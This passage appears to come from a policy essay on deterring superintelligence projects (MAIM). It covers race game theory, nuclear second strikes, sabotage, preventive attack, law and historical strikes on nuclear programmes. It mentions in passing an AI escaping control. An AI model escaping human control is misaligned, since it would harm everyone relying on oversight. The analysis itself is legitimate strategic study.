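As in the earlier example of a shared catastrophe, the term (1 − π)D drops out of the comparison, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). With I = 1, π = 0.5 and S = 0, that threshold is 2 for any value of D.

A state with no rival would compare deploying with not deploying, and with D = 100 it would hold back until the prize, V, reached 102. When V is between 2 and 102, which the paper calls the "suicide region", both states race to deploy a system that each expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed one. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

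A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With D = 100 and S = 0, its threshold falls to −18. It would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying a system it considers more dangerous.

The figure of 102 also appears in the nuclear table, at the same values of π, D and I, because when S = 0 the formula for a state with no AI rival is the same as the one for a nuclear first strike. The contrast between the two cases comes entirely from what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case it stays at peace, and in the AI race its rival deploys.

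The model thus assumes a determined rival. The paper contrasts its result with that of a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that restraint by both states can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In the RAND study, states decide whether to race at all, whereas the paper assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. According to the paper, waiting could still be safe for a time if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy.

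The other main assumption is that the winner dominates the loser completely (S = 0 in the formulas). Giving the loser a modest share changes the result surprisingly little. The threshold for leading rises from 2 to 4 with S = 0.25, and to 10 with S = 0.4. The incentive to be first disappears only if the two sides split the benefits evenly.

Total dominance also matters because it rules out retaliation. The paper assumes that the loser has no credible second strike. Suppose instead that the loser keeps a force with a 50% chance of getting through and inflicting a loss of 100 on a winner who tries to dominate it. Only the winner would bear this loss, so it would not cancel out. The threshold for leading would rise from 2 to 52, or to 92 if the force had a 90% chance of getting through. A winner could avoid the penalty by using its AI only for peaceful purposes, so the threat would deter domination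 more than deployment. But a state that could rely on such a force would have less to fear from coming second.

### The nuclear arsenal as the second strike

Several states already have a force of this kind, in their nuclear weapons. The dispute is over whether AI would leave it intact.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list advances that might take away a rival's ability to retaliate. AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or it might locate mobile missile launchers on land. It might also make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. According to the Modern War Institute article, AI could detect submarines by picking out tiny temperature changes in the sea or the faint wakes they leave.

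In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work because it would be so complex. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.

Some invented numbers show why testing matters. Suppose a strike needs 1,000 things to go right independently. The strike succeeds 37% of the time if each works 99.9% of the time, and 90% of the time if each works 99.99% of the time. With D = 100 and I = 1, the threshold for attacking is about 175 in the first case and about 12 in the second. The attacker would have to know which case applied, and peacetime trials of individual parts would not reveal how they worked together in a war.

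The defender could also make the attacker's task harder by building decoys, choosing its routes at random and isolating its command systems from outside networks. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where foreign navies could not hunt them. States would develop similar countermeasures to missile defences. American defences seem to have been one reason Russia began to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences could not intercept.

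Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist makes the stronger claim that combining data from many sensors to locate a whole nuclear force is computationally intractable, even for a superintelligent machine. His claim is less secure than Fearon's point about testing, because results about intractable problems usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and many rest on unproved assumptions. An attacker might need only good approximations. A firmer limit is that no amount of computing can recover information the sensors never collected.

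Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts this view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In Geist's view, AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception faster than detection. The Modern War Institute article gives the example of underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and notes that both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys. It predicts that the advantage will shift back and forth quickly, which would make it hard for a government to know when it was ahead.

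*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that a state would have to neutralize its rival's weapons before the rival understood what was happening and intervened. An early superintelligence might not be able to do that.

Fearon is more convincing on reliability. The advances on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's list are possible, but each would have to work almost perfectly, at the same time as the others and against an opponent trying to defeat it. Fearon's argument is weaker for countries with small or poorly protected arsenals, since its conclusion applies to well-positioned forces. Time may also favour the attacker, because AI can improve in months while a navy needs many years to build a new class of submarine.

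A partial improvement in the attacker's chances could be dangerous too. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy will attack, and AI raises its own chance of disarming that enemy from 10% to 30%, the threshold for striking first drops from 410 to 70. Fearon thinks a planned attack because of such an improvement is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false belief that a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm them could also lead to war.

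AI could weaken retaliation by interfering with the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if the weapons themselves survive. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI in nuclear command systems could leave leaders less time to think and encourage them to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A state that doubts its leaders could give the order in time might automate the response. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Automation might preserve the second strike, but it would also make accidental war more likely, so the force would do worse on the first of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

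If nuclear deterrence survives, it has a limited role in AI deterrence. A government could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but hardly against someone who disabled a data centre, because carrying out the threat would expose its own cities to retaliation. It would also struggle to use the threat to stop a rival from building better AI. Lonergan likewise expects states to deter particular military uses of AI more successfully than its development, because they cannot describe a future superintelligence well enough to say what they are forbidding.

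The arsenal would still matter to the race, because it would protect the loser. A state that can rely on its nuclear weapons to prevent conquest can let a rival finish first without losing its independence, though it might lose markets and influence. The winner would then lack the total dominance on which the suicide region depends, but the arsenal would not protect anyone from an AI that escapes control.

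### An AI sector that survives attack

Cold War planners spoke of a force "riding out" an attack, meaning that it would absorb the attack before responding. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the phrase for their AGI Rideout strategy, in which the United States would make its AI sector resilient enough to keep working through attacks and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals produced them. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

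Mazarr calls a similar plan Resilient Equilibrium. It would combine the promise not to attack Chinese AI with better intelligence on Chinese projects and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The plan centres on resilience, which for Mazarr includes data centres, power grids, cybersecurity and a population that knows how to cope with disruption. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep many different means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

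Some parts of an AI sector, such as trained models, would be easier to protect than a bomber force. A company can cheaply store copies of a model in many places, and one surviving copy is enough to start again. Wohlstetter's objection to dispersal does apply to computing power, however, because building another data centre may cost the defender far more than disabling it would cost the attacker. Sites that share software or a supplier might also fail together, just as a single method of detection could expose a whole fleet of submarines.

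A more basic difference is that a missile that survives an attack can destroy a city in the attacker's country, while a data centre that survives can go on training AI. Resilience alone therefore deters only by denial, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not threaten retaliation.

Suppose an attack on a rival's AI sector does the attacker 10 units of harm and, if it works, prevents a loss of 60. With an 80% chance of success, the attacker's expected gain is 38. If better protection cuts that chance to 10%, the expected gain falls to −4, and the defender has deterred the attack without threatening anybody. But suppose the attacker expects total defeat if the rival's AI project succeeds, and puts the loss at 600. Even with a 10% chance of success, the expected gain from attacking is then 50. A resilient AI sector is therefore stabilizing only if rivals think they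 could tolerate its success.

Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress and thinks they could, adding that new discoveries take years to turn into weapons and goods. Mazarr also sees little sign so far that Chinese experts expect a moment of sudden and severe disadvantage. If they come to expect one, resilience could make matters worse. The second half of AGI Rideout is useful here because a state that can counter its rival's new weapons has less to lose by coming second. But this would have to be true for China too, and an American programme of countermeasures would not reassure a government in Beijing that had none.

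### Retaliation in kind

A state could also threaten to answer sabotage with sabotage. Root models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a single round. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Later versions add repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes.

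Repetition matters because it lets a victim retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points per round if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. In a repeated game, each side could promise to leave the other alone until the other attacks, and then to attack in every later round. An attacker would then gain 1 point immediately and lose 2 in each later round. This threat is enough to deter sabotage if the race has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round.

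In a race to superintelligence, the threat of retaliation might not deter sabotage for long. As one side nears superintelligence, the other expects fewer chances for its rival to retaliate, just when its own incentive to sabotage is strongest.

Covert attacks weaken deterrence further. If the victim can identify the attacker only half the time, and otherwise carries on as before, the chance of another round must be at least one in two for deterrence to hold. If it can identify the attacker only a quarter of the time, the chance must be at least two in three. A laggard may also be glad to lose its own project if the leader loses its project too, and no amount of repetition would change that.

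One advantage of this threat over a nuclear second strike is that the ability to retaliate could survive a first strike without the expense of silos or submarines. The units that would retaliate, such as cyber commands and intelligence agencies, are mostly outside the AI sector, so an attack that wrecked every large data centre in a country might leave them unharmed.

A state's ability to retaliate might not survive a rival's success in building superintelligence. Mazarr objects to MAIM that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack altogether. The same applies to retaliation. If a superintelligent system could close the weaknesses in its owner's networks and defend its data centres, other states would lose their means of striking back even though nobody had attacked those means. Nuclear planners had to protect their retaliatory forces against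 an enemy's attack, but the greater danger for AI is that the means of retaliation become obsolete.

### Can MAIM do without one?

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because under MAD neither side could carry out a successful first strike. Both sides experimented with weapons and doctrines for one, but their senior leaders recognized that it would be futile. MAIM, by contrast, would make first strikes an established practice.

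Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the lack of a second strike is not a flaw in its design. This is correct but incomplete. Besides punishing aggressors, a second strike let each government wait through a crisis, knowing that it could still respond if attacked. Since MAIM has no second strike, it needs another way to make waiting safe.

A state might believe there is a 50% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. A dangerous project would do the state 100 units of harm, and trying to disable the project would do it 20. An attempt today would work 80% of the time, so acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 20 units. If the state waits six months, it will know whether the project is dangerous and can leave a harmless one alone.

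If the project will be as exposed in six months as it is now, waiting is worth 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 30, and the state should wait. If the rival is strengthening its defences and an attempt in six months would work only 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10, and the state should act at once, even though its evidence is no better than a coin toss.

Continued exposure could make it safer for states to wait under MAIM, as submarines did under MAD, though less fully, and this is a good reason for MAIM to discourage hardening. Mazarr is right that this inverts the nuclear logic, but the arrangement might still be stable. It would be more fragile than nuclear deterrence, because a state can safely wait only as long as its rival chooses to stay vulnerable, whereas a nuclear power could make waiting safe by protecting its own forces, whatever the other side did. Hendrycks and Khoja expect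 that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

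## Are threats against AI projects deterrence or preventive attack?

Threatening to disable an AI project can be deterrence, but carrying out the threat would usually be a preventive attack, because the project's owner would not have attacked anyone. MAIM's defenders mostly discuss the threat, while most of the criticism is about the attack.

### From a warning to an attack

Deterrence and compellence are uses of threats, while preemption and prevention are reasons for attacking: an enemy seems about to strike, or a rival may become more dangerous later. One state could do all four things to the same AI project:

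| The rival's project | What the other state does | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has not yet handed its research over to AI systems | Threatens to disable the project if it does | Deterrence |
| Has already done so | Threatens to disable the project unless it stops | Compellence |
| Could give its owner a strategic monopoly within a year or two | Disables it | Preventive attack |
| Is about to take part in an attack on the other state | Disables it | Preemptive attack |

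A threat can still deter a project that is already running if it is aimed only at the next step, such as starting an intelligence recursion. Once the recursion has begun, a threat can only try to compel the government to stop. Schelling observed that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because otherwise the target can stall. A government running a recursion would have strong reason to stall, since its AI would keep improving during negotiations.

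Writers on AI often use "preemptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. MAIM's advocates have used both words for their own threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja say states would disrupt projects they saw as "imminent threats". Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses "preemptive war" for a war to stop AI capabilities that a state regards as an intolerable future threat, though such a war is preventive by the usual definitions.

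One argument for the looser usage is that if superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, a rival's last chance to act might come long before any attack was under way. But the rival would then be acting on a different kind of evidence. A large AI training run shows only what a government might later be able to do, whereas troops massing at a border are some evidence of what it intends to do soon.

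Some sabotage would not be deterrence. A secret plan to disable a rival's best AI project, no matter what the rival did, would give the rival no reason to hold back, even if the plan worked.

### Why a state might prefer to fight now

Governments have sometimes wanted to attack a rival that had not yet done anything to them. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard explanation. War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result without the fighting. One obstacle, which political scientists call a commitment problem, is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep the settlement once it is stronger.

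Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, are dividing territory, trade and influence worth 100 in total. If they fight now, each can expect to win half but lose 25 to the war, leaving it with 25. Both would be better off with a permanent division that gave the declining state 30 and the rising state 70. But in a few years the declining state could expect to win only 10 by fighting, and the rising state would no longer have a reason to let it keep 30.

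Let V be the total at stake, p the share that the declining state could win by fighting now, and q the share it can expect after the balance has shifted. Fighting costs it c. The rising state can offer a concession worth t immediately, in a form it cannot take back later. The declining state does better by fighting now if

(p − q)V > c + t

In the example, the left side is 40 and c is 25, so the declining state fights unless its rival can hand over at least 15 at once. This can happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken. The rising state's current government may intend to keep its promises, but a later one might not.

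A declining state may accept poor odds if it expects the alternative to be worse. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, argues that the commitment problem could be unusually severe with superintelligence, because a state that had it might escape all the pressures that normally make governments keep their promises. Delaney adds that a dominant state might disempower its rival early to stop it from catching up. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot or will not credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

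Delaney suggests that the United States could try to bind itself by instructing its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new model without the same safeguard. This might prevent a future president from breaking a promise when no foreign state could. But China would have to verify the instructions, trust that the models would follow them, and be confident that no other model existed. Delaney also doubts that the United States would want to constrain itself so tightly.

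The other solution is to limit the shift in power. An agreement that keeps both states similarly powerful is easier to enforce than a winner's promise to treat the loser well, because each state can still respond if the other cheats. This is the best argument for the verified limits that Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will lead to.

Fearon doubts that AI would shift power enough to create the problem between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. If nuclear weapons protected the loser of an AI race in the same way, q might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The left side of the inequality would then fall from 40 to 10, which is less than the cost of the war, so the declining state would have no reason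 to fight.

The leading state may also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A leading state that expected to lose its monopoly would face the same inequality as a lagging state that expected to be dominated.

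### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr described threats to sabotage a rival's AI as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that its rivals may respond in proportion to preserve a balance of power. They accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt, as norms did to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

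This reply would be stronger if everyone could recognize a bid for dominance. A data centre that trains a commercial product can also train a system with military uses, and a company may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do. Two governments in a race could each describe their project as a defence against the other's. If a bid for dominance justifies sabotage, both would then claim the right to attack, and calling one the aggressor would not help keep the peace.

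The critics' other main worry is that the threat would make both sides jumpy. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, the three RAND researchers expect each state to scrutinize the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Brundage adds that the Cold War rivals had years to develop strategic concepts and channels of communication, whereas the situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

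The risk from false alarms adds up over time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of two states has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that it has to attack. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then 40% over five years and 99% over fifty. With a 1% chance per year, it is about 10% over five years. Such an arrangement might be tolerable for the few years Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, but it would be terrible if it were permanent.

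Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect "unstructured preemption" if states don't agree on measures to limit it, and they recommend such measures. They are right that MAIM should be compared with an unregulated race, not with peace. But adopting the threat as a policy could also add to the danger, because a state has to prepare the attacks it threatens. Mueller warns that the ability to carry out military punishment can create a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe. The rival might also see an attack on its military AI as the start of a wider war.

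Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Yet he also calls the doctrine profoundly destabilizing. Both criticisms can be true if states can do enough damage to start a conflict but too little to stop the project, which would be worse than being able to do no damage or being able to stop it.

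### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers read this as allowing a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

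Mueller writes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not. Under the *Caroline* test, bombing a data centre because its AI might give a rival dominance in a year or two would almost certainly be illegal, since there would be time to deliberate and try other means. The American *National Security Strategy* of 2002 argued for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to what modern adversaries could do. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument fits that broader reading better, but many states reject that reading, partly because it would let almost any government attack a rival it feared.

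Covert interference with a computer system may do too little damage to count as a use of force, though it could still violate the target's sovereignty. The law therefore restricts the mildest steps on MAIM's escalation ladder least. Because the UN Charter also prohibits threats of force, openly threatening missile strikes could be illegal even if no strike followed.

### Enforcing an agreed rule

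Brundage sees a critical distinction between striking because no rules exist and using a threat to enforce rules that states have already accepted. He proposes that states agree on basic standards for AI, such as maintaining human oversight and securing the most capable models against theft. Auditors would verify compliance. Violators would first face milder penalties, such as losing access to advanced chips, and then broader trade sanctions. In extreme cases, a coalition of compliant states could threaten security action.

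This is much closer to deterrence than an unannounced strike. A government would know which actions could bring an attack, and other states would have evidence from auditors as well as spies. The purpose of the threatened attack could still be preventive, but the target would have had a fair chance to avoid it.

Countries have attacked nuclear facilities to punish obstruction of inspections, but they have also attacked facilities that were under inspection. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes an American cruise missile attack on an Iraqi uranium enrichment plant in January 1993. The attack was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections that the United Nations had ordered after the Gulf War, and it significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. But Iraq's Osirak reactor was already under IAEA inspection when Israel bombed it in 1981, and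 the agency's director general said the raid was also an attack on the agency's safeguards.

Iraq's compliance did not protect its reactor because Israel did not trust the inspections to stop Saddam Hussein. An AI agreement would have to satisfy the most frightened state, not just most of its members. Enforcement would also be harder. After Iraq lost a war, the Security Council imposed inspections on it, but the United States and China can each veto any such resolution against themselves.

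### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes

By Fuhrmann's count, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Many of these attacks came during wars, when the attacker had less to lose by adding another target. Allied commandos and aircraft repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The cases most like MAIM are those in which a government considered attacking in peacetime.

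President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear bomb and seriously considered using force to delay it. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

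Kennedy's worst fears did not come true, and by 1972 an American president was visiting Beijing. The officials who recommended waiting had judged the future balance of power better than those who wanted to attack. They also knew roughly what a nuclear weapon could do, which nobody knows about superintelligence.

In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The raid's effect on Iraq's pursuit of the bomb is still disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a covert weapons programme. The programme had to take a slower and more difficult technical route and wasted a lot of effort, but a decade later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability.

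An attack can destroy years of work and still leave the attacker worse off. Suppose a programme is six years from a bomb and an attack destroys four years of work. At the old pace, the bomb would now take ten years. If the attack persuades the government to work twice as fast, it will take five, one year less than if there had been no attack. The government may also hide the new programme better. In 1991 some Iraqi facilities escaped American bombing because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

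In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple, but he refused because he believed that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

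Israel did not publicly admit until 2018 that it had bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, which made it easier for Syria's government to let the matter drop. Secrecy might likewise help contain a conflict over AI. But an unacknowledged attack is a poor way to communicate a red line to other states.

Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by striking three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders knew less about what remained of the programme. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran.

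In September 2025, between the two rounds of fighting, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but the outcome counts against MAIM. The first attacks may have delayed the programme, but they did not produce a stable relationship in which Iran held back and its enemies left it alone. By the usual definitions, they were also preventive rather than preemptive, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch.

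States have also long used methods short of bombing. A dataset described by Georgia Tech covers cases in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop adversaries from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. These methods may cause less destruction than an air campaign, but they show that "sabotage" of a research project can include violence against researchers.

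### What the dataset shows

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the dramatic ones. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of the subject. It covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that were only considered was a good choice, because a list of actual attacks would have left out China in 1964.

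They found that fear was the main reason for attacks. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them as earlier writers had predicted.

A history of violent conflict between two countries was one of the strongest warning signs. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) report a coefficient of 2.845 for it, with a standard error of 1.006. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the analysis with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

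The finding about retaliation needs more care, because Fuhrmann also describes several governments that called off attacks because of the likely consequences. Indira Gandhi approved an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then cancelled it at the last minute. Military risks helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea. The dataset still counts a government deterred at the final stage as one that seriously considered attacking, so it may be better evidence of why governments become interested in attacking than of why they go through with it.

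Sobek, Foster and Robison found, across many countries, that the risk of armed conflict rose as a state came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. The commitment problem predicts this, since the declining side has fewer chances left to act. If AI follows the same pattern, the most dangerous period would be when a project seemed close to success.

Governments can also be too afraid of nuclear blackmail. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. It found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed with such threats than other states. Governments that attack to prevent future nuclear blackmail may therefore be fighting to stop something that rarely works. Superintelligence might be more useful for coercion, but the nuclear record is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming so.

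### Targets that can hit back

Almost all of these cases involved a target without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. Fuhrmann finds that states have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed rivals. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese sites in 1969. But the only such attack in his survey came during a war, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

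Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state owns, and a nuclear power may not use them even after a painful strike on its own territory. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack Russian airfields that housed long-range bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale war, though, so it had less to lose than a government at peace would.

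The danger to an attacker can be large even if nuclear retaliation is unlikely. In the earlier example, a project had a 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and an attack that worked 80% of the time and involved a loss of 20 had an expected net benefit of 20. If the attack also carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war, which the attacker counts as a loss of 5,000, the expected net benefit falls to −30. But if the attacker thinks the project threatens its survival and puts the project's potential harm at 1,000 instead of 100, the expected net benefit is 330, even with the risk of nuclear war. As in the dataset, the perceived threat can outweigh very large losses.

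Some kinds of attack would raise the nuclear risk much more than others. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a strike with its longest-range missiles that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American leaders might have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed. China would therefore have a strong reason to begin with quieter methods, and so would the United States if it were attacking China.

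The earlier attacks were also physically easier. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility to destroy, and neither country was close to a bomb. The American AI sector is spread over many sites and companies. A rival could try to disrupt its fragile chip supply, but cutting off new chips would not stop a project that already had enough to finish.

The states that attacked or came closest to attacking were often the stronger side, protecting a lead. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it considered bombing China, and Israel is widely believed to have had its own when it bombed Iraq. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, stresses a scenario in which a state that is falling behind attacks the leader. Few states have done this in peacetime, and Japan, which did so in 1941, lost the war that followed.

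### One analyst's odds

In his article for IAPS, Delaney tries to put a number on the whole argument, taking China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a probability to each of three steps, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
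3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three estimates, which are one analyst's judgements, gives about 25%. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%.

Delaney thinks China watches American AI closely, but that its officials may find talk of total dominance too speculative to act on. The logic of sabotage seems strong to him, but he thinks China would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start, unless a war over Taiwan had already made attacks on American soil less unthinkable. He expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, though hawks might portray any concession as weakness. China could make a settlement easier by offering to restrain its own AI at the same time.

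Delaney's 25% is mostly an estimate of compellence by sabotage, rather than the chance that deterrence works, because in his calculation China has to act before the United States gives way. The first two steps, in which China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, have a combined probability of 42%. That leaves a 17% chance that both happen and the United States still does not back down. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected China to attack and itself to give in. That would be deterrence in the ordinary sense, but his three numbers do not measure how likely it is.

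## Where is the line when AI is a process and not a weapon?

A government can comply with a threat only if it knows what it must not do. Under MAD, that was clearly a nuclear attack, which happens at a particular moment, on someone's order and in full view. Superintelligence would come out of years of research, training and deployment, so a state that wants to deter it has to choose one stage of that work to forbid.

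Building nuclear weapons was also a long process, and governments found it much harder to draw lines within it than to draw them around nuclear use.

### One explosion and years of work

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. On September 3, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filter papers. Chemists found fresh fission products and worked out roughly when the explosion had happened. President Truman announced the test on September 23. The United States could detect it without a spy or Soviet permission because the wind had carried the evidence out of the country.

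The United States detected the Soviet test within days, but American intelligence had done much worse at following the programme behind the bomb. On September 20, three weeks after the test, the CIA still estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953.

AI development resembles a nuclear weapons programme, except that finishing a model produces no explosion or fallout for other countries to detect. Companies announce products, but they can use a model in their own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that helps to build AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.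 Many thought the models would be too useful to share with competitors.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of how an advance can go unnoticed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which took much less money and hardware to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. They found out because DeepSeek published the model, and might have found out much later if the company had kept R1 for its own use.

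### States that stop short of a bomb

Nuclear programmes are the closer parallel to AI partly because a state can go most of the way to a bomb without building one.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. Enriching uranium to 5% takes about two-thirds of the centrifuge work needed to reach weapons grade, enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths, and enriching it to 60% takes nearly all of it. In June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% but had not built a bomb.

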